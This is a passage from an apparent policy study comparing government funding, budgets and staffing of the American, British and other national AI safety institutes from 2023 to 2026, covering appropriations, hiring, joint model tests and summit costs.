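The Senate Appropriations Committee approved its version on 25 July by 26 votes to 3, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The committee's *Bill Summary* (2024) said that the bill "fully funds" the president's request for the institute. But according to the Computing Research Association, the committee's formal report, Senate Report 118-198, allowed NIST up to the requested level for the institute and for AI research, standards and testing combined, so the institute was not guaranteed the full amount.

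The Senate's proposal was still much better than the House's. It left the laboratories with almost as much as the administration had requested, so NIST could have expanded its AI work while taking less from other programs. The committee had also praised the creation of the institute and told NIST to keep consulting the public about its work.

### A second year at the old ceiling

The House and Senate never settled their differences. In August, the Computing Research Association had predicted that Congress would not finish the budget before the November election, and that a clear win for either party could delay it into 2025. Fiscal 2025 began under a stopgap law, and the Republicans then won the presidency and both chambers.

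Supporters also tried to establish the institute in law. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) had sections on the institute and on testbeds, and a part on international cooperation. Technology companies were still asking Congress to authorize the institute in October, but the bill expired with that Congress. A bill in the next Congress kept much the same outline but replaced the institute with CAISI.

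Authorization would have made the institute harder to ignore, though it would not have funded it on its own. The House committee had tied its support for AI research to existing laws, so the institute's supporters could have cited a law that named it.

In March 2025 Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year. It kept most accounts in this part of the budget at fiscal 2024 levels, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2025 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2025), and removed some of the money for local projects. It did not include the $47.7 million the administration had requested. The coalition behind the Public Knowledge letter noted two months later that NIST could again use up to $10 million for the institute.

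These provisions let NIST spend at most $20 million of its existing budget on the institute over fiscal 2024 and 2025. That figure does not include help from elsewhere in the government, such as staff on loan.

### Why the request failed

The spending caps of 2023 are the most obvious explanation. Congress had passed the Fiscal Responsibility Act to end a standoff over the national debt, and the act limited total appropriations for fiscal 2024 and 2025. Szakal named the act as a constraint in describing NIST's budget planning. Under the caps, an increase for one program generally meant less for another, and new bodies had few defenders.

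The caps made the AI request harder to fund, but they applied to broad totals and did not set NIST's budget, so Congress could still choose to fund it. The Senate committee worked under the same law and found room for the request, partly by assigning a larger share of the total to the bill that funds Commerce and the science agencies. The $47.7 million was also a small sum, about 0.06 percent of the $83.5 billion Congress had provided through that bill in fiscal 2024.

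In fiscal 2024, local projects took more than four times the requested AI increase from the research account alone. This shows that lawmakers could find money for things they wanted, but not that the institute would have received the money if there had been no local projects. When the continuing resolution removed some of these projects in 2025, total Commerce Department funding fell by $440 million from the year before, and the institute's ceiling did not change. Members of Congress had fought for projects they could point to at home, and without those projects many would have had little reason to spend the same money on NIST.

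Partisan objection is harder to measure. The House committee, which had a Republican majority, offered the laboratories the least and avoided the institute's name. NIST had also tied the institute to Biden by justifying its request as a way to carry out and extend his executive order, and Schumer had described the first $10 million in similar terms. Biden's successor dropped the order in January 2025, so the official reason for the request was gone by the time Congress wrote the continuing resolution.

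Partisanship probably made the request easier to drop, especially after the election, but it does not look like the original obstacle. Half of the senators who asked for the first $10 million were Republicans. Most Republicans on the Senate committee must also have voted for the bill that backed the full request, since only three members opposed it, though they were voting on the whole bill and may have cared little about this part. The House committee's report named NIST programs it refused to support, and the institute was not among them. Those programs were the agency's greenhouse gas measurements, a climate research center and its diversity initiative.

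The remaining explanation, that the institute was a low priority for Congress, fits the evidence best. In the continuing resolution, Congress departed from the previous year's budget by raising two Justice Department accounts and the limit on spending from a fund for crime victims, so it could have made an exception for NIST's AI work too. It had also protected 16 other areas of NIST research in fiscal 2024. Nobody with enough influence made the institute a condition of a deal in either year.

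Even the institute's supporters asked for little. The four senators wanted $10 million the same winter Congress was discussing how the United States could lead the world on AI. That spring, a Senate working group proposed spending $32 billion a year on AI outside defense, about 670 times the increase NIST had requested. The administration did treat AI as a priority within the laboratories, where it made up more than three-quarters of the new program money in the request. In the same submission, however, NIST asked for $178.3 million to modernize a single radiation physics building. The building may well have needed the money, but the comparison suggests that the institute was a low priority.

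Timing made the institute's low priority in Congress decisive. The institute was created too late for one budget request, and its second budget coincided with an election. Under a stopgap law, a new body that depends on growth needs someone to insist on an exception. In Kindleberger's terms, the United States was plainly able to pay, but at least Congress was not willing enough, since the administration had asked for more.

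### Funding after 2024

In May 2025, two months after the continuing resolution, the coalition behind the Public Knowledge letter asked House appropriators for the same $47.7 million in fiscal 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), another advocacy group, published a parallel letter urging Senate appropriators to grant NIST's request for additional AI funding. The supporters were still using a figure that NIST had drawn up for the previous president, before the institute became CAISI.

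For fiscal 2026 Congress allowed up to $55 million for NIST's AI work and reserved part of that for CAISI. The $55 million does not cover the same work as the institute's old ceiling, which was less than a fifth as large. A closer comparison is the $82.7 million NIST sought for all its AI work in fiscal 2025, which included a $35 million base. If the $55 million covers roughly the same activities, NIST gained at most $20 million over that base, less than half of the increase it had sought.

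A Republican Congress provided the later money, under a president who had dropped Biden's order, which also weakens the idea that Republicans objected to government work on AI testing as such. But the money came after the institute had been renamed, and more than a year after the United States hosted its partners at the San Francisco meeting. While American officials were making their strongest claims to lead, the institute had to work within the $10 million ceiling.

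## What the United Kingdom and other allies spent

Britain gave its institute far more money than Congress let NIST spend on the American one. The British institute probably received less than the £100 million that ministers announced in April 2023, which was for a taskforce with other work besides safety. Among the other members of the International Network, only Canada set aside new money in 2024 to fund an institute over a stated number of years. The European Union and Singapore used existing funds, and no reliable separate figures exist for the other five members that year.

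### What the £100 million was for

UK funding began as industrial policy. The government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* promised "initial start-up funding" for a Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a large AI system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that can do many tasks. The taskforce would spend the money on infrastructure for these models and on public service procurement, which would give British developers a customer. It expected to launch the first pilots in public services within six months.

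Ministers modelled it on the Covid Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought vaccines and helped companies make them. That was a more obvious precedent for a body meant to get a technology built and used than for one meant to find out whether the technology was dangerous. Safety was still part of the plan. Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan said the greatest capability Britain could develop was in the safety and reliability of AI systems, but her main reason was that businesses and the public would then trust AI enough to adopt it.

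By September 2023 the taskforce had been renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written parliamentary answer, Viscount Camrose (2023) made clear that the £100 million was start-up funding for the same body, so the renaming did not bring a second £100 million.

When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November, the institute took over only its safety research and model testing. According to the UK government, the taskforce's other two core jobs, finding new uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the country's AI capabilities, stayed in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government did not say how it would divide the money among the three jobs, so the £100 million is best read as an upper limit on what the institute inherited.

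Ministers nevertheless counted the whole sum when they claimed the UK was the world's biggest funder of AI safety. Donelan repeated the claim to MPs in December, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). She was probably right, since the United States had not yet provided any money for its institute and Canada had not announced an institute. But part of the sum was originally a fund for getting AI into public services.

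### How much Britain spent in each year

The government did not say in April how long the £100 million would last. But in November it pledged to repeat the 2024–25 amount until 2030, which implies that it had already planned some spending for 2024–25. The £100 million most likely covered 2023–24 and 2024–25, but ministers did not give a figure for either year when they made these promises.

The first clear annual figure is the £66 million that DSIT allocated to the institute for 2025–26. It planned £60 million a year after that. If the government was keeping its promise to repeat the 2024–25 amount, the institute would have received roughly £60 million to £66 million that year. That would leave £34 million to £40 million of the original sum for 2023–24, which is plausible because the taskforce was still hiring its first researchers.

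This reconstruction could easily be wrong. Labour won the general election of July 2024 and was not bound by a promise from Rishi Sunak's ministers. The parts of the taskforce that stayed in DSIT may have used much of the £100 million. The Bletchley summit cost DSIT £27.7 million in 2023–24, according to its *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request. It is unclear whether any of that came from the taskforce's money.

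The comparison with the United States does not depend on these details. Over fiscal 2024 and 2025, NIST could spend at most $20 million on the American institute, about £16 million at the exchange rates of the time. Britain would have matched that if a sixth of the £100 million had gone to safety work. The British institute had a budget of £66 million the following year, so it very probably received much more than a sixth.

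It is harder to say how much of the British money was new. The government said it would pay for the institute's later years from its research and development budget, which it was already increasing to £20 billion a year. The money may therefore have been new for AI safety without increasing the government's planned research spending. NIST's $10 million was not new money for the agency as a whole, since it came from NIST's other laboratories.

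### A second £100 million, grants and computing power

In February 2024 the British government announced a second AI package, worth just over £100 million, which people often confuse with the first. It came with the government's response to a consultation on regulating AI. Most of the money was for university research, including nine new research hubs, and £10 million was to help existing regulators learn about AI. The government would hand out the £10 million over 2024–25 and 2025–26, according to a ministerial answer republished by Parallel Parliament (2024). Adding the two packages would give a total of £200 million for "AI safety", but about half of that had little to do with testing advanced models.

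The institute did run its own research grants. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the government announced £8.5 million for work on "systemic" AI safety, which looks at how AI affects the sectors and institutions that use it. Applicants could include partners from other countries. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* (2024), proposals were due on 26 November 2024 and the institute would formally award the first grants in February 2025. So researchers received none of this money in 2024, although accounts of what Britain did that year often include it.

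The £8.5 million was worth about $11 million, slightly more than NIST could spend on the entire American institute in a year. NIST's failed request included a larger sum for grants, $14 million.

The institute has since added other grant programs. According to SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund*, the first Challenge Fund offered £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each, enough for at least 25 projects. A larger program, the Alignment Project, supports research on making AI systems act as their developers intend. It had more than £27 million for about 60 projects when the UK government published *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

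Adding these sums to the institute's budget would overstate British public spending. The AI Security Institute counts more than £15 million in grant funding as part of its work, so at least some of the grants probably come out of the same yearly allocation. The Alignment Project, which the institute runs, also has private funding, including £5.6 million pledged by OpenAI, whose models the institute tests.

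The institute gets valuable computing power that does not appear in its budget. Running large numbers of tests on advanced models requires specialized chips, which are expensive and were scarce in 2023. The government promised the institute priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of public computing facilities for AI researchers. One of them was Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol that the taskforce had helped set up, according to the trade association techUK (2024).

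In April 2023 the government put the cost of the Research Resource and a separate exascale supercomputer at around £900 million, and said this was on top of the taskforce's £100 million. Counting the whole £900 million as spending on AI safety would greatly overstate British support, because most of the computing time was for other researchers, but leaving it out entirely would understate it. A fair figure would be the price the institute would otherwise have paid for the computing time it used, but the government did not give that price when it promised the access.

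### Why Britain could move quickly

Sunak and Donelan did not need a new law to set up or fund the taskforce, which reported directly to them. In October 2024 a Labour minister was still saying that the government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing (Clark 2024, in *Artificial Intelligence*). By then the institute had been testing models for months.

Donelan told the committee of MPs that the government was acting without legislation because passing a law in Britain takes about a year, and companies would release their next models within six months. "We did not really have a year," she said. The committee's chair was not entirely satisfied, because the government had written in its policy paper that it expected to give regulators a new legal duty on AI. Donelan's reasoning about regulation also applied to testing. She added that officials in Brussels had told her the EU's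 AI Office would not be fully working for another two to three years.

It also helped that Parliament votes on totals for each department and ministers decide most of how the money is spent. For 2025–26, DSIT asked Parliament for about £14.7 billion in capital spending, a category that includes research. The institute's £66 million was less than 0.5% of that. A breakdown that Parliament published later divided the capital budget into areas such as the space agency, the Met Office and national measurement, with no separate line for the institute. An MP who wanted to stop the institute's funding could only have voted against the budget for most of British science.

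The US Commerce Department could create an AI safety institute almost as fast as Britain did, but it could not expand one much without Congress. President Biden's budget request for fiscal 2025 would have given NIST up to $47.7 million more for AI, or about £37 million. That is not far below the £50 million a year that Britain would have spent if it had split its £100 million equally over two years. A good part of the gap between the two countries' spending therefore came from how they set budgets.

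A parliamentary majority helped Sunak, but it does not seem to have been essential. Justin Trudeau's Liberal government in Canada did not have one in 2024 and still created an institute through its yearly budget. A Canadian government that loses a budget vote normally falls, so other parties think carefully before voting down a budget over a small item. In both countries, the executive wrote the budget and the legislature rarely rewrote it.

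It also mattered where each government put its institute. DSIT had a research budget of nearly £14 billion in 2025–26, so it could find £66 million with little difficulty. NIST had to take its $10 million from laboratories that had a budget of $857 million. The closest British equivalent to those laboratories is the National Measurement System, which maintains the country's measurement standards and had an allocation of £130 million. If ministers had told it to fund the institute, it would have lost half its money, which would surely have caused a dispute.

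Ministers can also reorganize the institute quickly against its wishes. In 2026 Andy Burnham's new government abolished DSIT and moved the institute into the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reported that Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, feared the wider reorganization would take 12 months and wanted an assurance that the institute would not lose momentum. Being closer to the prime minister may help the institute, but nobody outside the government had much say in the move.

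### British funding since 2025

In the Spending Review of June 2025, the Labour government set aside £240 million for the institute, out of £2 billion for its national AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. DSIT (2025) later published the yearly amounts:

| Financial year | Planned budget, £ million |
|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 66 |
| 2026–27 | 60 |
| 2027–28 | 60 |
| 2028–29 | 60 |
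| 2029–30 | 60 |

The £240 million covers the last four years. DSIT described it as enough to maintain current operations but warned that all the figures in its plan were a guide, since it might move money between programs or years. Even so, the British institute could plan to hire people for several years. No American institute had a comparable funding plan in 2023 or 2024, and the US institute could not be sure of its funding beyond the next deadline in Congress.

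The plan would also cut the institute's yearly budget by 9% after 2025–26 and then hold it flat while prices rose, even though DSIT expected its total research budget to grow faster than inflation. The government had kept to the 2030 date in Sunak's promise, but whether it kept to the amount depends on how much the institute received in 2024–25.

The government changed course in October 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, equal to half its four-year settlement. *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, an AFP report in The Straits Times, linked the package to growing concern about cyberattacks and to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The industry association techUK noted in *Budget Bytes* (2026) that it had asked for more funding for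 the institute in its submission to the Treasury.

The Treasury did not say how many years the £120 million would cover, though in the same announcement it spread £23 million for the new AI Economics Institute over three years. If the £120 million is also spread over three years, starting in April 2027, the AI Security Institute's budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million a year. If the money covers fewer years, the annual increase will be larger but end sooner.

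The package also included £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. This is the third British announcement of £100 million in this field in less than four years, and like the second, it is separate from the institute's budget. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. The credits are worth what the lab would otherwise have paid for the same access, which could be much less than their list price.

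### Canada, the European Union and Singapore

Canada's figure is the easiest to interpret because it was new money for a stated purpose over a set period. In its April 2024 budget, the federal government promised C$50 million over five years to create an AI safety institute. That averages C$10 million a year, or a little over US$7 million, which is nearly three-quarters of what Congress allowed for the American institute.

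The C$50 million was a small part of a C$2.4 billion package for AI, most of which was for computing power. Counting the whole package as safety spending would be the same mistake as counting Britain's £900 million for supercomputers. Canada was also slower than Britain to start. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with the Canadian institute in May 2024, but the Canadian institute did not open until November, shortly before the San Francisco meeting. It can have spent very little of its five-year budget by the end of 2024.

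The European Commission's AI Office had €46.5 million (about $50 million), which appears to be five times the American ceiling, though most of the difference may come from the office's other duties. Besides enforcing the EU's AI Act, it promotes the use of AI by European businesses and coordinates policy. One of its several units handles safety.

The Commission moved the €46.5 million from existing budgets, much as NIST did with its $10 million. The figure is usually reported without the number of years it covers, so any annual amount would be a guess. Leaving it out would be equally wrong, because an enforcement official who checks whether a company has assessed its model's risks needs some of the same skills as a researcher who tests the model. The €46.5 million is best treated as an upper limit on what the EU spent on the kind of work that the American and British institutes did.

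In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Singapore's government provided S$50 million (about US$37 million) for the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University. The centre worked on technologies for trustworthy use of data, such as ways for organizations to analyze sensitive information without revealing it to each other. In 2024 Singapore made the centre its AI safety institute.

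Joining the Network this way cost Singapore little because it already had the researchers and the premises, and some of the centre's earlier work was relevant to AI. But the S$50 million reflects how much the government valued digital trust in 2022, so it is a poor measure of how much Singapore decided to spend on AI safety after the British and American announcements. Estimating that would require knowing how much of the centre's work changed in 2024.

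### Five members without a separate budget

Japan and South Korea both had national institutes by the end of 2024, but there is no reliable separate budget figure for either in this period. Japan opened its institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on cybersecurity and computing skills, and several ministries took part. South Korea opened its institute in November, just after the San Francisco meeting, inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large government laboratory. Both institutes had offices and staff, but much of the spending on them would have been within the accounts of the larger organizations.

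France had no institute when it joined the Network. In early 2025 it created a national institute for evaluating and securing AI (INESIA) by linking existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria. It did not create a new legal body or announce a separate budget. The linked bodies were already working on AI, so INESIA's launch date does not reliably show when French spending began.

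In early 2024, Britain announced £800,000 for joint research with France, along with a partnership between the UK institute and Inria, according to techUK's *UK Government doubles down efforts to deploy AI across the public sector*. The money counts as British spending, however the two countries shared the work.

Kenya also joined the Network without an institute, so it had no institute budget to report. Its officials took part as part of their wider work on technology policy. Australia had no institute in 2024 either. Its government later decided to establish one and announced A$29.9 million (about US$20 million) for it in late 2025, too late to count as a contribution in 2023 or 2024. The Australian institute has since signed an agreement with its British counterpart, as reported in ADS's *UK and Australia pact to address fast-moving AI security risks*.

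The public figures for 2023 and 2024 cover very different things:

| Member | Announced sum | Period | Source of the money | What else it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £100 million | Probably 2023–24 and 2024–25 | Start-up funding for the taskforce | AI in public services, national AI capability |
| Canada | C$50 million | Five years from 2024–25 | New money in the 2024 budget | Nothing outside the institute |
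| European Union | €46.5 million | Unclear | Moved from existing budgets | Enforcing the AI Act, promoting AI |
| Singapore | S$50 million | From 2022 | Funding for an existing research centre | Wider research on digital trust |
| Japan | No separate figure | – | Within a larger public agency | – |
| South Korea | No separate figure | – | Within a government laboratory | – |
| France | No separate figure | – | Existing public bodies | – |
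| Australia | None for an institute until 2025 | – | – | – |
| Kenya | No institute | – | – | – |

Only the British and Canadian sums are close enough to the American one to compare directly, and the British one needs a large allowance for the taskforce's other work. A country with no figure was not necessarily free riding. Japan, for example, probably spent more than Kenya, but the size of the difference is unknown. The figures do show that the United States was not the largest funder. Britain was well ahead of it, and had announced its funding almost a year before Congress allowed NIST to spend anything on an institute.

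## Who did the work

The British institute had several times as much money as the American one in 2024, but the difference in staff was probably much smaller. CSIS reported in autumn 2024 that the more established institutes each employed roughly 20 to 30 people, most of them technical experts. It counted the American institute among the most established. The British institute later grew much larger.

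### The American team

The US institute had no director for its first three months. On 7 February 2024, the Biden administration named Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic policy adviser who had helped draft the executive order on AI, as director, according to Newsday (2024). Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo also made Elham Tabassi of NIST the institute's chief technology officer, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

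Five more leaders joined in April, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. The best known was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety. At OpenAI he had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. His job was to design and run tests of advanced models and contribute to guidance on testing them and reducing their risks.

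Most of the other leaders had managerial or outward-facing jobs. Mara Quintero Campbell ran operations, Adam Russell worked on strategy, Rob Reich dealt with civil society groups, and Mark Latonero led international engagement. Tabassi's technical role may have been brief. In June, *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024) identified Tabassi as NIST's Chief AI Advisor and presented the work of a lab that NIST ran alongside the institute.

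Kelly and Latonero came to the institute from the White House, and Campbell came from another Commerce agency. Reich was on public service leave from Stanford University. Commerce did not say whether any of their previous employers still paid them, so the number of leaders on loan to the institute is unknown.

Latonero was the only leader with a specifically international job, which was to work with other institutes, multilateral organizations and standards bodies. By June 2024, the institute was working with Japan, Kenya, Canada and Singapore as well as its British and EU partners, and was planning the San Francisco meeting. The size of his team is not public, but even three people would have been a tenth of a 30-person institute.

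### How quickly Britain hired

The United States took longer than Britain to choose a leader, but once it had one, it recruited a senior researcher at least as fast. The British dates below come from the Centre for Future Generations, and the numbers in brackets are days since the announcement of the taskforce or institute.

| Step | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 24 April 2023 | 1 November 2023 |
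| First leader | 18 June 2023 (55) | 7 February 2024 (98) |
| Senior researchers in place | By 7 September 2023 (136) | 16 April 2024 (167) |

Britain reported its first research leads, Yarin Gal and David Krueger, 81 days after appointing the taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. The United States named Christiano 69 days after appointing Kelly. The Centre counts 74 days because it dates Kelly's appointment to 2 February. The EU was slower than both, and still had no chief scientist or head of its AI Office's AI safety unit more than 104 days after the office launched.

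By September 2023 the British taskforce had hired people with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies and laboratories. It tripled that total to 150 years within a few months. Combined experience is an odd measure of staff because it depends partly on career length and doesn't show how many people were hired. At an average of five years each, 50 years would mean ten people and 150 would mean 30.

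Jade Leung came from OpenAI, where she had led the governance team. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's most prominent AI researchers, joined the advisory board. The two governments were recruiting from a small pool of people. Rumman Chowdhury, another early British hire, also appears in Tabassi's slides as an associate on a NIST project.

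In May 2024 the British government said that its institute had more than 30 technical staff in London and would open an office in San Francisco that summer. The office would be near OpenAI and Anthropic, and near researchers who did not want to move to Britain. The US institute also had staff in San Francisco. CSIS's range of 20 to 30 looks slightly low for Britain. CSIS also relied partly on private conversations, so its range is best treated as approximate for the United States too.

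Britain's early recruitment seems to have helped it in its dealings with companies. Some AI developers told the Centre that they had chosen to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. The Centre called this evidence anecdotal, and companies have reasons to flatter a government that tests their products.

Elsewhere, the institutes were mostly still recruiting, so any headcount for 2024 would mostly count planned staff. CSIS expected the safety unit of the EU AI Office to have about 50 staff, which would make it larger than the whole American institute. Japan, Singapore and South Korea were still hiring and setting priorities in the autumn of 2024, and Canada's institute did not open until November.

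### What limited American hiring

A lack of money is the usual explanation for the American shortage of testing experts. In *Highlights for Responsible AI from the Biden Administration's FY2025 Budget Proposal*, Kraprayoon, Anderson-Samways and colleagues warned that the United States was falling behind its allies in testing expertise. They cited Britain's hiring of Irving, Summerfield and Gal, and argued that attracting such people would take much more money than Congress had given the American institute.

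The $10 million ceiling was high enough to pay for more than 30 people. In its request for fiscal 2025, NIST put salaries and benefits at about $172,500 for each full-time equivalent. At that rate, 30 people would cost $5.2 million a year, just over half of the ceiling. The rest had to cover computing power, contracts and offices. The institute also had to recruit without knowing whether Congress would fund it the following year, and that uncertainty may have discouraged hiring more than the ceiling did.

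Pay was another obstacle. NIST budgeted $163,796 a year for each scientist in its highest grade, $139,251 in the next and $99,097 in the one below that. Only 12 of the 44 positions it requested were in the highest grade. Individual salaries could differ from these planning figures, but experienced researchers at the leading AI companies could earn several times as much.

British pay was somewhat more flexible. The institute has advertised senior technical jobs at up to about £145,000, or roughly $185,000 at 2024 exchange rates. More than half of that is an allowance for technical skills on top of an ordinary civil service salary, which lets the institute pay specialists more without changing everyone else's pay scale. The total is still far below what AI companies pay, so pay alone is unlikely to explain why senior people joined.

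Working conditions probably mattered more. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a startup within the government, with backing from the prime minister's office, access to models before release and priority on public supercomputers. A researcher who took a pay cut to join could expect the equipment and access needed for the job. The American institute had a respected parent agency and its own agreements with companies, but its future was much less certain.

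Federal hiring rules slowed the Americans further. NIST's *Minutes of the Tuesday, June 11, 2024, Hybrid Meeting* (2024) record that the agency had received exceptions to the normal hiring rules for jobs in fields such as AI. Seven months after Harris announced the institute, NIST was only beginning to use these exceptions and had asked Congress to expand them.

NIST also had few people it could transfer. It had about 3,400 employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* (2024), so an institute of 30 would have been less than 1% of the agency. But few of those employees were AI specialists, and some of NIST's other services were already short of staff. Its chief metrologist, James Olthoff, told the June meeting that 60% of the calibration staff in one division could retire and that customers were waiting twice as long for calibrations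 as they had five years earlier.

### The joint tests of late 2024

The institute's workload grew faster than its staff. Biden's executive order gave NIST a series of deadlines, most of them in July 2024. By October, the institute and the AI Innovation Lab had delivered five products between them, and the institute had signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on research and testing.

Then Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 added another list, which Locascio (2024), in *Intersections of AI Work at NIST*, summarized for NIST's advisers. Within 180 days, the institute had to:

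- test at least two frontier models before their release
- issue detailed guidance for developers on evaluating and managing risks
- develop or recommend benchmarks for capabilities that could threaten public safety or national security.

It also had to coordinate with other agencies on classified tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to submit an annual report to the national security adviser, with the first due within 270 days.

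In the same months, the American and British institutes carried out their first joint tests. They tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to Longterm Wiki's *US AI Safety Institute*, a partly machine-written reference page. Each institute ran its own tests, on subjects including biology, cyberattacks and software development, and they published the results together in November and December.

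This division of work saved less labour than readers might expect from joint testing, because the two institutes tested the same subjects separately and both needed specialists in each field. Each would have needed fewer specialists if one had tested only for help with cyberattacks and the other only for help with biological weapons. But separate tests let each institute check its findings against the other's, which is valuable when the methods are new and a single team could easily make a mistake.

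Neither institute has said how many people took part. Suppose the US institute had 30 staff and ten worked on a test, while the rest worked on guidance, research, administration and foreign partnerships. If those ten were split evenly among three subjects, each subject would have about three people, working to a release date the company had set. If one of them resigned, the institute would lose about a third of its capacity in that subject. The institute's staff was also preparing to host the Network's first meeting in San Francisco.

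### The consortium as unpaid labour

The day after Kelly's appointment, the government launched a consortium of companies, universities and civil society groups to support the US institute, as reported in AIwire's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute and 200-Member Consortium* (2024). By June it had more than 280 members. They worked in five groups, on risk management for generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red teaming, and safety and security.

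NIST was used to relying on people outside its regular staff. The year before, more than 2,000 volunteers had joined its public working group on generative AI. Across the agency, guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers slightly outnumbered employees. Tabassi's slides listed 18 people on two NIST evaluation teams, and six of them were associates, students or others without a regular federal job.

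The amount of work the consortium did is unknown, but if each of its 280 members contributed half a day a month, they would supply 1,680 working days a year, about as much as seven or eight full-time employees. That would be a substantial addition to an institute of 20 to 30 people. Kelly told NIST's advisers that the working groups' feedback on the documents Biden's order required had already been "invaluable".

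The members' contribution was useful mainly for guidance, because many readers can find gaps in a draft and companies know which recommendations they could follow. Members could also help develop benchmarks and test environments. But NIST staff still had to organize the groups, settle disagreements and write the final text. The institute had 280 member organizations and at most 30 staff, or more than nine organizations for each employee.

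The consortium could help much less with testing unreleased models. Its members included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, and a company was unlikely to give its competitors early access to a new model through the government. Most members also could not take part in classified work on weapons, and companies that volunteered experts had an interest in how strict the tests were. The institute therefore relied almost entirely on its own employees and staff borrowed from other agencies for its most sensitive work.

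### Staffing since 2025

The American leaders began to leave around the change of president. By December 2024 Locascio was preparing to leave NIST for a nonprofit, and Kelly left the institute in February 2025. The Longterm Wiki mentions 73 layoffs before the institute became CAISI. That is more than twice the institute's likely size in the autumn of 2024, so the figure almost certainly refers to NIST as a whole.

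In slides for its advisers that June, NIST (2025) wrote that CAISI would stay within the agency and become industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI systems. NIST planned for CAISI to work regularly with its other AI programs and with other parts of the Commerce Department. This could give CAISI access to more specialists than it employs, but it also makes CAISI's real size harder to measure. CAISI does not seem to have a public headcount comparable to the British one.

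As of mid-2026, the British institute counted more than 100 technical staff, excluding its policy, operations and strategy teams. That was at least three times as many as in May 2024, when it had just over 30. Many of its early leaders had stayed. Leung was chief technology officer and advised the prime minister on AI, Irving was chief scientist, Summerfield was research director and Hogarth was still chair. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, where he had been chief AI officer.

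## Who paid for the joint work

Most of the money and staff counted so far went to national institutes, which helped other countries only when they published or shared their work. Hegemonic stability theory is mainly about goods that several countries use together. The nearest equivalents in 2023 and 2024 were two summits, a scientific report, the International Network's first meeting and joint test, and a set of research pledges. Britain paid most of their known cost. The largest known American sum was $3.8 million from the foreign aid agency, only part of which was for research the Network had agreed on.

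### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit officially cost £27.7 million (about $35 million), far more than any other known payment for joint work in these two years. The American institute, at $10 million a year, would have needed about three and a half years to spend as much.

DSIT gave the figure as a single total, so it is unclear how much went on security, the venue or staff. The total covers only DSIT's spending, so any costs to the police or other ministries would be extra. Visiting governments presumably paid for their own delegations.

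Only part of this money paid for something like a public good. The summit produced understandings on testing and a plan for a scientific report, which were useful to governments that had paid nothing. It also gave Rishi Sunak two days of publicity as the leader of a country that wanted to be known for AI safety. His guests also got some of the publicity, including Kamala Harris, who used the trip to announce the American institute.

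South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in May 2024. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* called it a "mini summit", held partly online and alongside the AI Global Forum, a conference with mostly the same participants. It was therefore probably much cheaper than Bletchley, though neither host seems to have published a cost. The United States was not a host but used the summit to launch the Network.

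### A working meeting in San Francisco

The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the Network's first meeting in November 2024, and the US institute became the Network's first chair. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International*, a fact sheet released on the opening day, described a two-day technical working meeting for experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

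The two departments do not appear to have published what they spent. A working meeting of this kind costs far less than a summit of national leaders, and even $1 million would be about 3% of what Britain spent on Bletchley. But it would have been a tenth of the US institute's annual ceiling, which may be one reason it helped to have the State Department as a partner.

Britain also paid for an event in San Francisco that week. The UK institute had announced an invitation-only conference there on 21 and 22 November, according to a freedom of information request that DSIT answered. The conference was about the safety frameworks in which AI companies explain how they will handle severe risks. The two events overlapped, so experts could attend both on the same trip.

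Before the meeting, the Network had completed its first joint test. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led it, using Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They tested the model's general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, which matters to any government that wants to compare its tests with another's.

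The main resource used was probably specialists' time. Three members of the Network led the work and all ten could use the lessons, so it was a fairly clear case of a shared good. The United States was one of the three leaders, and its contribution would not appear in a list of grants. Singapore was another, though its economy is about a fiftieth the size of America's.

### The international scientific report

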